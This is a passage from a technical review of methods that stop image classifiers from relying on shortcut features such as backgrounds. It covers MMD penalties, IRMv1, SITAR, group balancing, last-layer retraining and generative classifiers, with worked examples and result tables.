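Pairs are rare, but nuisance labels often come with the data, for example as a record of which scanner produced each image. Makar and colleagues use such labels to compare the network's internal representations $\phi(X)$ across the two values of the nuisance. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P_0,P_1)=\sup_{\omega\in\Omega}\big(\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\omega(\phi)]-\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[\omega(\phi)]\big).$$

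Here $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the distributions of representations for images with land and water backgrounds, respectively, and $\Omega$ is a set of test functions. The MMD is the largest difference between a test function's average under $P_0$ and its average under $P_1$. If $\Omega$ is rich enough, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

In training, a kernel makes the calculation practical. The kernel scores the similarity of two representations, from near 1 when they are close to near 0 when they are far apart. Write $\bar k_{00}$ for the average similarity between land images, $\bar k_{11}$ for the average between water images, and $\bar k_{01}$ for the average across the two groups. Then

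$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\bar k_{00}+\bar k_{11}-2\bar k_{01}.$$

If the two averages within groups are 0.8 and the average across groups is 0.5, the squared MMD is 0.6. If the representation contains no information about the background, all three averages are equal and the squared MMD is zero.

The full objective is

$$\min_{h,\phi}\ \sum_i u_i\,\ell\big(h(\phi(x_i)),y_i\big)+\alpha\,\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_u,$$

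where $h$ is the final classifier, $\alpha$ the penalty coefficient and $u_i$ the weight that makes label and background unrelated. The same weights enter the kernel averages. With unlimited data, reweighting alone would remove the shortcut. In a finite dataset a few heavily weighted images have a large influence, which makes the result unstable, and the penalty reduces that instability.

Networks can overfit the penalty, so the MMD is small on training images but larger on new ones. Makar and colleagues therefore choose $\alpha$ and the kernel's width in two steps. They measure the weighted MMD on each validation fold and discard every model whose MMD differs significantly from zero, then keep the most accurate of the rest. This adds a pass-or-fail test to a method that otherwise sets no limit on the MMD. The test is lenient, because a model may pass only because the folds were too few or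 too small to reveal a difference.

#### What the theory predicts

The first prediction is about shifts that change only how often each label occurs with each background. Makar and colleagues prove that if the MMD on reweighted data is at most $\tau$, the expected loss after any such shift is less than the loss on balanced data plus $2\tau$. With $\tau=0.01$ and a balanced loss of 0.30, the shifted loss stays below 0.32. The proof requires that the representation determine the label and that the test functions include certain combinations of label and loss. It also uses the true MMD, which an engineer can only estimate.

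The second prediction is that the penalty should help even when there is no shortcut. Makar and colleagues compare two sets of linear classifiers by their Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Lower complexity leaves less room to overfit. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average land image and the average water image. Let $B_\Delta$ bound the part of an image that lies along $\Delta$, and $B_r$ the rest. For $n$ training images and weights of length at most $A$, the upper bounds are

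$$\text{L2 limit only: } \frac{A\sqrt{B_r^2+B_\Delta^2}}{\sqrt n} \qquad\qquad \text{with } \mathrm{MMD}\le\tau:\ \frac{A B_r+\tau B_\Delta/\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sqrt n}.$$

If $A=1$, $B_r=1$, $B_\Delta=2$ and $\tau=0$, the bound falls from $2.24/\sqrt n$ to $1/\sqrt n$. With an L2 limit alone, reaching the same bound would take five times as many images. The restriction does not lower accuracy on balanced data, because the best classifier already ignores the background and so remains in the smaller set. The reduction in the bound is largest when the background varies more than the object does, as in photos of a small bird against a wide lake. These are upper bounds, though, so the actual errors may not differ by this much.

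#### What the experiments found

For the first experiment, Makar and colleagues built their own version of Waterbirds from gulls and warblers. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on it 20 times, with a new split and new combinations of bird and background each time, and flipped 1% of each kind of label at random. Bird and background were unrelated in one training setting and agreed 90% of the time in the other. The test sets covered a range of agreement rates. They scored classifiers by AUROC, the probability of ranking a random waterbird above a random landbird, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

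In the unrelated setting, every method was stable across the test sets, as the theory predicts, but the MMD-penalised classifiers had the highest AUROC on all of them. This setting is the better test of the second prediction because there was no shortcut to remove. In the 90% setting, the reweighted penalty again did best, and its lead was greatest on the test sets least like the training data. The best classifier without an MMD penalty combined reweighting with L2 regularisation. Makar and colleagues also removed parts of their method in turn. Most of the improvement came from using the weighted penalty in training, and a smaller gain came from the two-step selection. An unweighted penalty gave a classifier that was fairly stable across test sets but inaccurate on all of them.

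The second experiment used real chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, with pneumonia as the label and the patient's sex as the nuisance attribute. Makar and colleagues left out many healthy women, so that 90% of the women in training had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. Their formula then gives a healthy woman a weight of 7 and a woman with pneumonia a weight of one third. In the shifted test set, half of each sex had pneumonia, so sex no longer predicted the label. The table gives mean AUROC over five runs, with standard errors in brackets.

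| Method | Same link as training | Link removed |
|---|---|---|
| L2 regularisation | 0.71 (0.063) | 0.62 (0.066) |
| L2 regularisation, reweighted | 0.86 (0.010) | 0.69 (0.019) |
| MMD penalty, unweighted | 0.75 (0.033) | 0.70 (0.013) |
| MMD penalty within each label | 0.73 (0.050) | 0.71 (0.024) |
| MMD penalty, reweighted | 0.85 (0.007) | 0.75 (0.006) |

Plain L2 regularisation is a weak baseline here. On the first test set it scored far below reweighted L2 and varied widely between runs, although sex predicts pneumonia there just as it does in training, so a classifier that can use sex should do well. This suggests that some of its training runs went badly. Reweighted L2 is the fairer baseline because it also uses the nuisance labels. Compared with reweighted L2, the MMD penalty raised AUROC from 0.69 to 0.75 when sex no longer predicted pneumonia and lowered it by 0.01 when it still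 did. Some of the 0.06 gain may come from the two-step selection, which the baseline did not use.

The result supports penalising a known nuisance over limiting the weights in general, but not constraints over penalties, since the table includes no constraint.

The penalty within each label should also be free of bias, but it did worse in both experiments. Makar and colleagues suspect that splitting each batch by label as well as by sex leaves too few images for a reliable estimate. They acknowledge that the shortcut must be known in advance to use their method, and that they developed it for a single nuisance attribute with two values.

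### Penalising attention to the background

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, use nuisance labels to discourage a classifier from relying on the same parts of the image as a background detector. They train two networks side by side, one to predict the label and one to predict the nuisance. Grad-CAM, a method for explaining image classifiers, produces a heatmap $H$ of the regions that most raise each network's score. The objective adds a penalty on the similarity $S$ of the two heatmaps:

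$$\ell_{\text{label}}+\lambda_c\,\ell_{\text{nuisance}}+\lambda_s\,S\big(H_{\text{label}},H_{\text{nuisance}}\big).$$

They tested it on Spawrious, a set of AI-generated dog pictures in which the links between breed and background change at test time. In training, each breed mostly has one background in the easy version and has two in the hard version. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with standard deviations over three runs. GroupDRO trains on the loss of the worst group, and DANN learns features from which a second network cannot identify the environment.

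| Method | Easy (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.1 ± 2.0 | 54.9 ± 2.5 |
| GroupDRO | 90.3 ± 1.0 | 54.4 ± 1.4 |
| DANN | 87.6 ± 1.2 | 55.4 ± 9.3 |
| eX2L, absolute difference | 88.1 ± 1.1 | 66.3 ± 8.7 |
| eX2L, Jensen–Shannon distance | 87.7 ± 2.5 | 38.0 ± 36.1 |

The gain of about 11 points on the hard version is large, but it comes from three runs with widely varying results and from the best of five ways to compare heatmaps. Another of the five did worse than ERM. eX2L also depends on drawing training images equally from every available combination of label and nuisance. In preliminary tests on Waterbirds, the absolute-difference version had a worst-group validation accuracy of 85.7% with equal sampling and 53.4% with ordinary sampling. GroupDRO is therefore a better comparison than ERM, which used ordinary sampling, because GroupDRO samples the groups equally, as eX2L does.

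A heatmap shows which parts of an image influence a network's prediction, which is only a proxy for the features the network uses. The proxy works better for backgrounds than for colour, because a dog and the snow behind it occupy different pixels, while a digit and its colour occupy the same ones. eX2L still reached 67.6% worst-group accuracy on ColoredMNIST, against 63.8% for GroupDRO, so separating the heatmaps may not be the only reason it works.

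### Turning IRM's constraint into a gradient penalty

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns Arjovsky and colleagues' environment-based definition of invariance into a constrained optimisation problem. It minimises the summed loss $\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)$ over $\Phi$ and $w$, subject to the constraint that $w$ is the best final layer for each environment. Checking this constraint requires a separate optimisation in each environment to find the best final layer. Repeating this at each training step would be impractical, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty on how far $w$ is from optimal.

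"Invariant Risk Minimization" first considered penalising the squared distance between $w$ and the best final layer in each environment. In a small regression example, this distance jumped at the invariant solution. As the representation's dependence on the shortcut shrinks towards zero, the best final layer compensates with an ever larger weight, so the distance grows just before the dependence disappears. The paper instead penalises how far $w$ violates the equations that define the best final layer, a measure that changes smoothly.

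That left a loophole. Shrinking the representation and enlarging the final layer by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged, but it can make the penalty as small as one likes. They closed it by fixing the final layer at the number 1 and letting $\Phi$ produce the prediction itself. The result is IRMv1:

$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

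The gradient shows whether multiplying all the scores by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in environment $e$. If so, the classifier is under- or overconfident there.

In ColoredMNIST, a classifier that uses only colour does best on the pooled data by assigning a probability of 85% to the label associated with the colour, which gives a score of $\ln(0.85/0.15)\approx1.73$. Multiplying this score by 0.80 would work best in the environment where colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time, and multiplying it by 1.27 would work best in the 90% environment. The gradients at $w=1$ are about 0.087 and −0.087, and their squares add up to a penalty of 0.015. A classifier that recognises every digit and ignores colour is right 75% of the time in both environments, so its penalty is zero if it assigns 75% probability to each prediction.

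The colour classifier has the lower task loss, at 0.85 summed over the two environments against 1.12 for the digit classifier. The penalty has to outweigh that difference of 0.28, which requires $\lambda$ to exceed about 19. Including classifiers that mix the two cues would change the exact threshold, but the example shows that a small coefficient can leave the shortcut in place.

Arjovsky and colleagues state that, for linear final layers, the solutions approach those of the constrained problem as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. They also warn that the penalty is generally non-convex. The penalty can fail with deep networks because a flexible enough network can satisfy the IRM objective without being robust. In Medina and colleagues' tests, IRMv1's worst-group accuracy was slightly above ERM's on the easy version of Spawrious, but on the hard version it was 35.2%, almost 20 points below ERM's.

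### Adding noise along suspected shortcuts

SITAR, the method of Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, uses neither pairs nor nuisance labels nor environments. It starts with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers $z$ and reconstructs the image from them. A coefficient $\beta$ in its training encourages each number to control a separate property, such as colour or stroke shape. SITAR then treats the numbers that correlate most with the label as suspected shortcuts. With $\mu_j$ the average value that the encoder gives for number $j$, the suspicion score and the noisy code are

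$$v_j=|\mathrm{corr}(\mu_j,y)|,\qquad \bar z=z+\alpha\,(v\odot e),$$

where $e$ is standard Gaussian noise, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. Alongside the autoencoder's own loss, the classifier minimises

$$\ell\big(f(\bar z),y\big)+\lambda\,\lVert f(z)-f(\bar z)\rVert^2$$

on average over the noise. The second term is a consistency penalty on artificial pairs, each made of a code and its noisy copy.

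For small noise, the difference in output is approximately $\alpha\sum_j v_j e_j\,\partial f/\partial z_j$. Squaring it and averaging over the noise removes the cross terms, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(z)-f(\bar z)\rVert^2\approx\alpha^2\sum_j v_j^2\left\lVert\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}\right\rVert^2.$$

The penalty flattens the classifier most along the suspected directions. On coloured digits, the number that controlled colour had a correlation of about 0.72 with the label. The method therefore penalises the classifier's slope along that number about 50 times as heavily as the same slope along a number with a correlation of 0.1. The loss on the noisy codes adds further slope and curvature terms, also in proportion to $v_j^2$.

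The noise had to be aimed, since equal noise in every direction did not improve accuracy on colour-reversed digits. Aimed noise also failed when $\beta$ was so small that colour was spread over many numbers. When colour matched the label on every training image, ERM scored 0% on reversed colours and SITAR 70.3%. When colour carried no information, SITAR scored 68.8% on data like the training set and ERM 74.4%. Pal and colleagues call this drop modest and expected. Accuracy can fall in this way when the suspicion of a shortcut is wrong, because the numbers that best predict the label may then describe the digit.

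The SITAR paper argues for reducing a classifier's sensitivity to suspected shortcut features instead of deleting them, and compares SITAR with Chroma-VAE, which discards part of the latent code. Both methods were trained on images in which the shortcut always matched the label. On CelebA hair colour, worst-group accuracy was 58.9% for SITAR and 54.4% for Chroma-VAE. On Waterbirds it was 31.0% for SITAR, 11.2% for Chroma-VAE and 23.9% for standard training (ERM). These results fit the argument that a softer constraint helps when the suspected features are a poor proxy for the shortcut, as is likely on Waterbirds because backgrounds are hard to compress into a few separate numbers. However, the two methods differ in other ways, and 31% is still poor accuracy.

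With features from a pretrained network and ordinary training data that included some exceptions to the shortcut, SITAR scored 87.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 72.6% for ERM. On tissue slides from two hospitals absent from training, SITAR scored 83.3% and ERM scored 81.6%, a difference smaller than SITAR's standard deviation of 2.1 points.

### Learning from a known stable feature

Sometimes experts can identify the stable feature more easily than the shortcut. Radiologists know that the width of the joint space indicates osteoarthritis of the knee, even if nobody has listed the marks each hospital leaves on its X-rays. *Teaching Invariance Using Privileged Mediation Information* (Zapzalka and Makar, 2026) uses such measurements during training and does not require anyone to name the shortcut. Zapzalka and Makar consider invariance penalties difficult to enforce in practice.

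The measurement $m$ is a mediator, which means that the label affects the image through it. In their main method, TIPMI, a teacher $\hat g$ learns to predict the label from the mediator alone, and a student $f$ then learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs from the image:

$$\min_f\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-\hat g(m_i)\big)^2.$$

Each image gets its target from a teacher trained on other images, which prevents the student from copying the teacher's overfitting. Only the student is needed at test time, so nobody has to measure new patients' joints by hand. A simpler alternative, the mediator bottleneck model, predicts the mediator from the image and then the label from the mediator, but it may need two large networks at test time. Zapzalka and Makar report that both methods outperform several leading ones on two image datasets and one text dataset.

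In an earlier workshop paper, Zapzalka and Makar (2024) ran tests in which the shortcut matched the label on every training example. The mediators were the bird's outline for Waterbirds and the joint-space width for the knee X-rays. On both datasets, TIPMI did about as well as L2 regularisation on data like the training set and better on every shifted set, while GroupDRO did no better than L2. Zapzalka and Makar left out IRM and the MMD penalty because neither is well defined when the shortcut has no exceptions.

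The theory assumes that the image fully reveals the mediator and that the mediator carries the label's whole effect on the image. Even then, a shortcut that predicts the label perfectly in training remains a problem. If the outline identified every bird with certainty, the teacher's outputs would equal the labels, and the background would predict them just as well. The student can benefit only if the teacher's confidence varies from bird to bird in a way the background does not explain.

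### How generic penalties can strengthen a shortcut

Knowing some of the stable features is not always enough. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, study a linear layer that predicts the label from three kinds of feature:

$$\hat Y=\beta_c C+\beta_u U+\beta_s S.$$

$C$ stands for known causes of the label, $U$ for unknown causes, and $S$ for shortcuts. A pretrained network supplies $U$ and $S$ mixed, so the engineer cannot tell them apart and has to penalise both. The L1 penalty sums the absolute values of their weights, and the L2 penalty sums the squares. A third penalty, EYE, is a variant of L1 designed to favour the known causes.

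One of their synthetic tests shows why this can go wrong. The label and the shortcut in training are

$$Y=4C_1-\tfrac12C_2+U_1+2U_2,\qquad S=-\tfrac12C_2+U_1+2U_2,$$

so $4C_1+S$ predicts the label exactly. With inputs scaled to equal variance, a classifier that uses the two real causes has weights of 1 and 2 on them and an L1 penalty of 3. A classifier that uses the shortcut instead needs one weight of about 2.29, so its penalty is lower. One shortcut can stand in for several causes, and L1 rewards that economy. As expected, L1 put all of this weight on the shortcut.

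The L2 penalty is 5 if the classifier uses only the real causes and 5.25 if it uses only the shortcut, but splitting the weight about equally between them reduces it to roughly 2.6. Minimising the penalty therefore shifts about half the weight from the real causes to the shortcut, and the classifier fails when $S$ becomes random at test time.

Hong and colleagues also offer a proof that L2 never increases the weight on a shortcut, but this contradicts their own experiment, in which L1, L2 and EYE all increased the classifier's dependence on $S$. The proof shows that certain combinations of the weights shrink, which does not imply that each weight does. Suppose the label equals $U$ and the shortcut is a slightly noisy copy of $U$. Without a penalty, the shortcut has zero weight. With L2 it gains some, because two weights of 0.5 incur half the penalty of a single weight of 1.

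The harm depends on how closely the shortcut and the unknown causes correlate. In a test where that correlation rose from about zero to 0.41, the L2 classifier's squared error on test data rose from almost zero to 1.48, and EYE's from 0.20 to 5.89. Without any penalty, the error at 0.41 was 0.24. L1 had almost no error until the correlation reached 0.41, where it matched the unpenalised classifier. All the penalties succeeded when the shortcut correlated only with known causes, because the classifier could use those causes instead of the shortcut without being penalised.

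One other penalty worked in all the synthetic tests. It divides each feature's L2 penalty by the feature's estimated causal effect. Hong and colleagues set these effects by hand, to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for every other feature, so the method did not have to identify the shortcut. Like the chest X-ray results, its success favours a targeted penalty over a generic one, but it does not show that these effects can be estimated from images.

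The exact calculations apply only to a linear layer over ready-made features. When Hong and colleagues tried a small neural network with ten units in its first layer and penalised the weights on its inputs, the generic penalties failed even when the shortcut correlated only with known causes. A suitable penalty coefficient worked well with a linear layer on coloured digits, but the known concepts came from a network trained on randomly coloured digits, and few engineers with a shortcut problem have such a network.

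When a deep network learns its own features, there is no list of causes to exempt from the penalty, but limiting the weights still favours whichever feature can predict the label with the smallest weights. If a background signal is ten times as strong as a beak signal, it needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect on the score, so its L2 penalty is a hundredth as large. This could help explain why stronger weight decay lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, though they did not isolate the cause.

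The objection applies less to penalties that measure the nuisance directly. In Makar and colleagues' reweighted data, the bird's shape is unrelated to the background, so a representation of shape alone incurs no MMD penalty. A consistency penalty suppresses a real cause only to the extent that the pairs accidentally differ in it. The objection applies more to SITAR because it selects features by their correlation with the label, and real causes also correlate with the label.

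## The case for changing the data or the last layer instead

Most of the methods above use nuisance labels or invariant pairs, and anyone who has these can change the training data instead. Sampling the exceptions to a shortcut more often has the same effect as Makar and colleagues' weights. The shortcut no longer predicts the label, so relying on it doesn't reduce the training loss under ERM. This approach has no constraint level or penalty coefficient to choose. If the network has already learned the stable feature, refitting the last layer may be enough.

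### Balancing the groups

Group-balanced sampling draws equally from every combination of label and nuisance attribute. On Waterbirds, the 56 training images of waterbirds on land would supply a quarter of the draws, so each would appear about 21 times in a pass of 4,795 images. The network may then memorise those 56 images and still use the background to classify every other bird.

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) trains on the worst group's loss. In Sagawa and colleagues' version, the objective is

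$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \Big[L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big],$$

where $L_g$ is the average training loss in group $g$, $n_g$ is the number of images in it and $C$ is a tuned constant. The extra term gives priority to small groups, which usually generalise worse. It is seven times as large for a group of 8 images as for a group of 392. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and updates the network on the weighted sum. These weights resemble the multipliers in primal-dual training, but they respond to the task loss, and nothing in the objective measures invariance. A network that memorises the rare images has a low training loss in every group, so GroupDRO needs strong weight decay or early stopping.

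Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting (DFR), takes a network trained by ERM and refits only its last layer on a set with equal numbers of images from each group. It assumes that the network's features already include the stable one and that the last layer merely gives the shortcut too much weight. According to Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, the balanced set works best if the network has not trained on it. The rarest group limits the size of this set. UrbanCars has about ten training images per class in which both background and object contradict the label, so a set balanced over all eight groups would contain about 80 of the 8,000 images.

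Both methods help considerably when the rare groups are large enough. With pretrained networks, *Inference Dynamics* reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 75.8% for ERM, 91.0% for GroupDRO and 89.8% for DFR. On UrbanCars the figures are 47.7%, 68.9% and 66.2%, so worst-group accuracy remains much lower with two nuisance attributes than with one.

### Adding edited images

Counterfactual augmentation fills the rare groups with edited images. If the nuisance is known, engineers can paste a bird onto a new background and keep its label. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) does not require anyone to name the nuisance first:

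1. A generative model edits each image just enough to change the biased classifier's prediction.
2. A teacher, in practice a human expert, judges whether the true class has changed.
3. If it has not, the edit altered something irrelevant, such as a watermark, and the image joins the training set with its original label. The method discards the other edits.
4. The classifier trains further on the enlarged set.

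The edited images tend to fall into the rare groups, because a classifier that relies on the watermark changes its prediction when the watermark changes.

### Comparisons with invariance methods

Delzer and Bender applied five corrections to the same biased ResNet-18 networks, one network for each of nine settings. Eight settings had 800 training images, with only eight in each rare group. Their images ranged from artificial squares to tissue slides from two hospitals. The ninth setting, Follicles, used microscope images of ovarian follicles, where size was the shortcut and the smallest group had 93 training images.

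Two of the corrections, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, target invariance. Both estimate a nuisance direction by comparing the features of images in one class with and without the nuisance attribute. P-ClArC projects that direction out, while RR-ClArC adds a fixed-weight penalty on the output's sensitivity to it. Both received the true nuisance labels, as did DFR and GroupDRO. The table averages Delzer and Bender's results over the nine settings and gives Follicles separately. Mean group accuracy is the unweighted average over the four groups.

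| Method | Mean group accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Follicles, mean group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7 | 22.3 | 72.5 |
| DFR | 68.8 | 35.8 | 82.7 |
| GroupDRO | 71.3 | 48.4 | 79.2 |
| P-ClArC (projection) | 75.2 | 47.9 | 76.6 |
| RR-ClArC (penalty) | 78.9 | 60.5 | 79.8 |
| CFKD (edited images) | 84.1 | 63.4 | 83.9 |

CFKD, the strongest of the five methods, changes the data, but the two that only rebalance existing images have the lowest mean group accuracy. One of them, DFR, had just 32 images for refitting the last layer, and eight images are too few to represent each group. On Follicles, where it had 372 images, DFR came within about a point of CFKD and beat both invariance methods.

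The comparison put DFR and GroupDRO at a disadvantage. DFR reused training images, and GroupDRO started from an already biased network, although engineers normally use it from the beginning. CFKD's teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information the other methods lacked. The validation sets contained only two images from each rare group, which made the choice of settings unreliable. On one version of the tissue slides, neither CFKD nor RR-ClArC improved mean group accuracy, while DFR raised it from 75.4% to 81.8%.

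*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared oversampling with penalties when counterexamples were less scarce. The nuisance agreed with the label on 95% of training images, and the test sets reversed that link. The networks produce two short lists of features, one for predicting the label and one for predicting the nuisance. Most of the penalties discourage statistical dependence between the lists, which can be measured by distance correlation or mutual information. Adversarial training penalises features from which a second network can predict the nuisance. The scores below are AUROC in per cent on the reversed test sets, with standard deviations over five folds.

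| Method | Chest X-rays, sex as nuisance | Retinal scans, artificial filter as nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46 ± 4 | 74 ± 15 |
| Oversampling | 84 ± 5 | 90 ± 9 |
| Adversarial training | 64 ± 4 | 93 ± 5 |
| Distance-correlation penalty | 49 ± 9 | 88 ± 5 |
| Distance correlation with oversampling | 85 ± 4 | 98 ± 0 |
| Mutual-information penalty | 85 ± 3 | 97 ± 1 |

Oversampling did almost as well as the best penalty on the X-rays. The distance-correlation penalty barely helped alone, perhaps because label and sex were correlated in the training data. Features that accurately predict the two are then also dependent on each other, so the penalty conflicts with the task. Balancing the data removes that conflict, and combining it with the penalty worked better than either alone on the retinal scans. Engineers can therefore combine the two approaches, as Bai and colleagues did when they added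 GRIT to GroupDRO.

Balancing also leaves information about the nuisance in the network. Müller and Berens predicted the patient's sex from the features meant for the diagnosis. Their accuracy was 85% for ERM, 67% with oversampling and 54% with oversampling plus distance correlation, where chance is 50%. The leftover information may do no harm if the aim is accuracy after a shift, but it matters if the features must reveal nothing about the nuisance.

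Sceptics already had a broader argument from DomainBed, a benchmark Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in 2020. It tuned every method under the same protocol, and well-tuned ERM matched methods designed for invariance. Delzer and Bender note that later benchmarks have given mixed results, with ERM sometimes still equal or ahead. Müller and Berens' results suggest one reason. On handwritten digits with stroke thickness as the nuisance, no method improved much on ERM when the training correlation was 85% or lower. At 98%, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points of AUROC. DomainBed's finding is therefore a poor guide to datasets with a very strong shortcut.

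### When a group is missing

Balancing requires images from every group. Waterbirds-100 has none for two of its four groups, so sampling cannot draw from them, GroupDRO has no loss to minimise for them, and DFR cannot assemble a balanced set. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) objects to DFR because even when a rare group is present, it may have too few images to represent its variety. The same paper points out that each additional shortcut splits the groups further.

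Invariant pairs can supply the missing information. Surner and colleagues used 124 pairs to raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100 from 37.9% to 86.3%. A known symmetry, such as swapping the colours of digits, would work even if colour matched the label on every training image.

However, these successes depend on the extra information, and constraints without it also fail. P-ClArC needs at least one class that contains both values of the nuisance attribute, and Waterbirds-100 has none. Anyone who has pairs can also add them to the training set as ordinary labelled images. Each pair contains one image from a missing group, so 124 pairs would provide 124 counterexamples for balancing the data or retraining the last layer. Surner and colleagues' main comparison on Waterbirds-100 does not include that baseline, only ERM and methods that use bounding boxes or language to direct the network's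 attention. Delzer and Bender report that CFKD also works with empty groups because it generates the missing images, though it then relies on the teacher to label them correctly.

On ColoredMNIST, where recolouring is easy, Surner and colleagues list 73.1% for a method that trains on recoloured images and 72.8% for IPG. The recolouring method also penalises inconsistent outputs, so the result does not isolate the effect of the added images.

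### Generative classifiers

Both balancing and invariance penalties usually require someone to name the shortcut or supply examples of it. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, instead train a model of what images in each class look like, then apply Bayes' rule:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\ \big[\log p(x\mid y)+\log p(y)\big].$$

For images, the classifier uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. To classify a photograph, the program adds random noise to it and has the model predict that noise twice, once given the label "waterbird" and once given "landbird". It repeats this with many noise samples and chooses the label with the lower average error.

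An ordinary classifier that uses the background to fit most training images soon has a small loss on them, so it learns little more from them. A generative model must model the whole image, so it keeps learning about the bird. Li and colleagues trained every network from scratch and used no shortcut labels, even for model selection. In the table, the shifted score is worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and CelebA, and accuracy on slides from a new hospital for Camelyon17.

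| Dataset | ERM, familiar data (%) | Generative, familiar data (%) | ERM, shifted (%) | Generative, shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |

Little of the CelebA gain comes from the generative approach itself, because an ordinary classifier trained with equally frequent classes reached 68.9%. The Waterbirds gain is much larger, although training from scratch makes the ERM baseline unusually weak. The diffusion model also had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the smallest ordinary classifier, but larger ordinary classifiers did no better.

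Li and colleagues studied the mechanism in artificial data with one stable feature, one shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and many noise features. When the stable feature varied little within each class, a simple generative classifier gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When they made the stable feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data. The generative classifier favours whichever feature is most consistent. On ColoredMNIST, where colour agrees with the noisy training labels more often than the digit does, it could therefore rely on the shortcut.

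Classification is also slow because every image requires many passes through a large network for each class. Li and colleagues say it currently takes too much computation to be practical.

### Information and computing cost

A method that trains without nuisance labels may still need them to choose its settings, since accuracy on ordinary validation data rewards the shortcut. Every method compared in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used group labels for final model selection, including those that train without them. These labels may matter a lot for Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a network, gives extra weight to the images that the network misclassified, and trains again. Surner and colleagues quote its published worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 81.1%. In Li and colleagues' tests, without pretrained weights or group labels for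 selection, it reached 42.1%, below ERM.

The training times in the table are Surner and colleagues' estimates, except those marked "measured". The measured ratios come from Müller and Berens' convergence times, which they rounded to whole minutes.

| Method | Information for training | Information for validation | Training time (ERM = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-balanced sampling | nuisance labels | validation loss in Müller and Berens | 0.3–1.2, measured |
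| GroupDRO | nuisance labels | nuisance labels | 1 |
| DFR | nuisance labels for a balanced set | nuisance labels in Delzer and Bender | no estimate; ERM plus refitting the last layer |
| JTT | nothing beyond class labels | nuisance labels on a small set | 2 |
| IRM | environments | varies between studies | 2 |
| Distance-correlation penalty | nuisance labels | validation loss in Müller and Berens | 2.2–6, measured |
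| IPG | pairs | images from the shifted environment on ColoredMNIST | 3 as run; about 1.5 with smaller pair batches |
| CFKD | a teacher's judgement of edited images | the same judgement | no ratio; the costliest in Delzer and Bender |
| Generative classifier | nothing beyond class labels | class labels | no ratio; 2–3 days on one graphics processor |

IPG's estimate is $1+2B_I/B_D$, where $B_I$ is the number of pairs in a batch and $B_D$ the number of ordinary training images. With a quarter as many pairs as ordinary images, the estimate is 1.5, and accuracy was comparable in Surner and colleagues' tests. The formula counts passes through the network and assumes the same number of epochs (passes through the training data) as ERM, but some methods need far more. Although GroupDRO's estimate is 1, it typically needed several hundred epochs to reach its best validation score in Delzer and Bender's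 tests. The mutual-information penalty matched oversampling on the X-rays but took 52 minutes to converge, compared with 2 minutes for oversampling and 6 for ERM.

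## Can a penalty of the right size find the same classifier?

An engineer who has pairs or nuisance labels and decides not to change the data must choose between a constraint and a penalty. Ramirez and colleagues object that there may be no fixed penalty coefficient that reaches the constrained solution. Whether one exists depends on how the task loss trades off against the constraint violation. For shortcuts, the evidence suggests that what the constraint or penalty measures matters more than whether its weight is fixed.

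### When the two problems agree

A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. When the task loss $L$ and the violation $g$ are both convex, a penalty can recover the constrained solution $\theta^*$, provided that the solution has a valid multiplier. This is a number $\lambda^*\ge 0$ that makes the slopes of the two terms cancel:

$$\nabla L(\theta^*)+\lambda^*\nabla g(\theta^*)=0.$$

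If the constraint has slack at the solution, the multiplier is zero. Ramirez and colleagues prove that with $c=\lambda^*$, the constrained solution also minimises $L+c\,g$. This solution is the only minimiser if $L$ is strictly convex.

Suppose a classifier has one weight $w$ on a water feature, with task loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and violation $9w^2$. ERM sets $w=1$. A constraint level of 0.09 lowers $w$ to 0.1, where the slope of the loss is −0.9 and the slope of the violation is 1.8. The multiplier is therefore 0.5, and minimising the penalised objective with $c=0.5$ also gives $w=0.1$.

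No such coefficient exists for a constraint level of zero. The solution is then $w=0$, where the loss has a slope of −1 but the violation has a slope of zero, so no multiplier makes the two slopes cancel.

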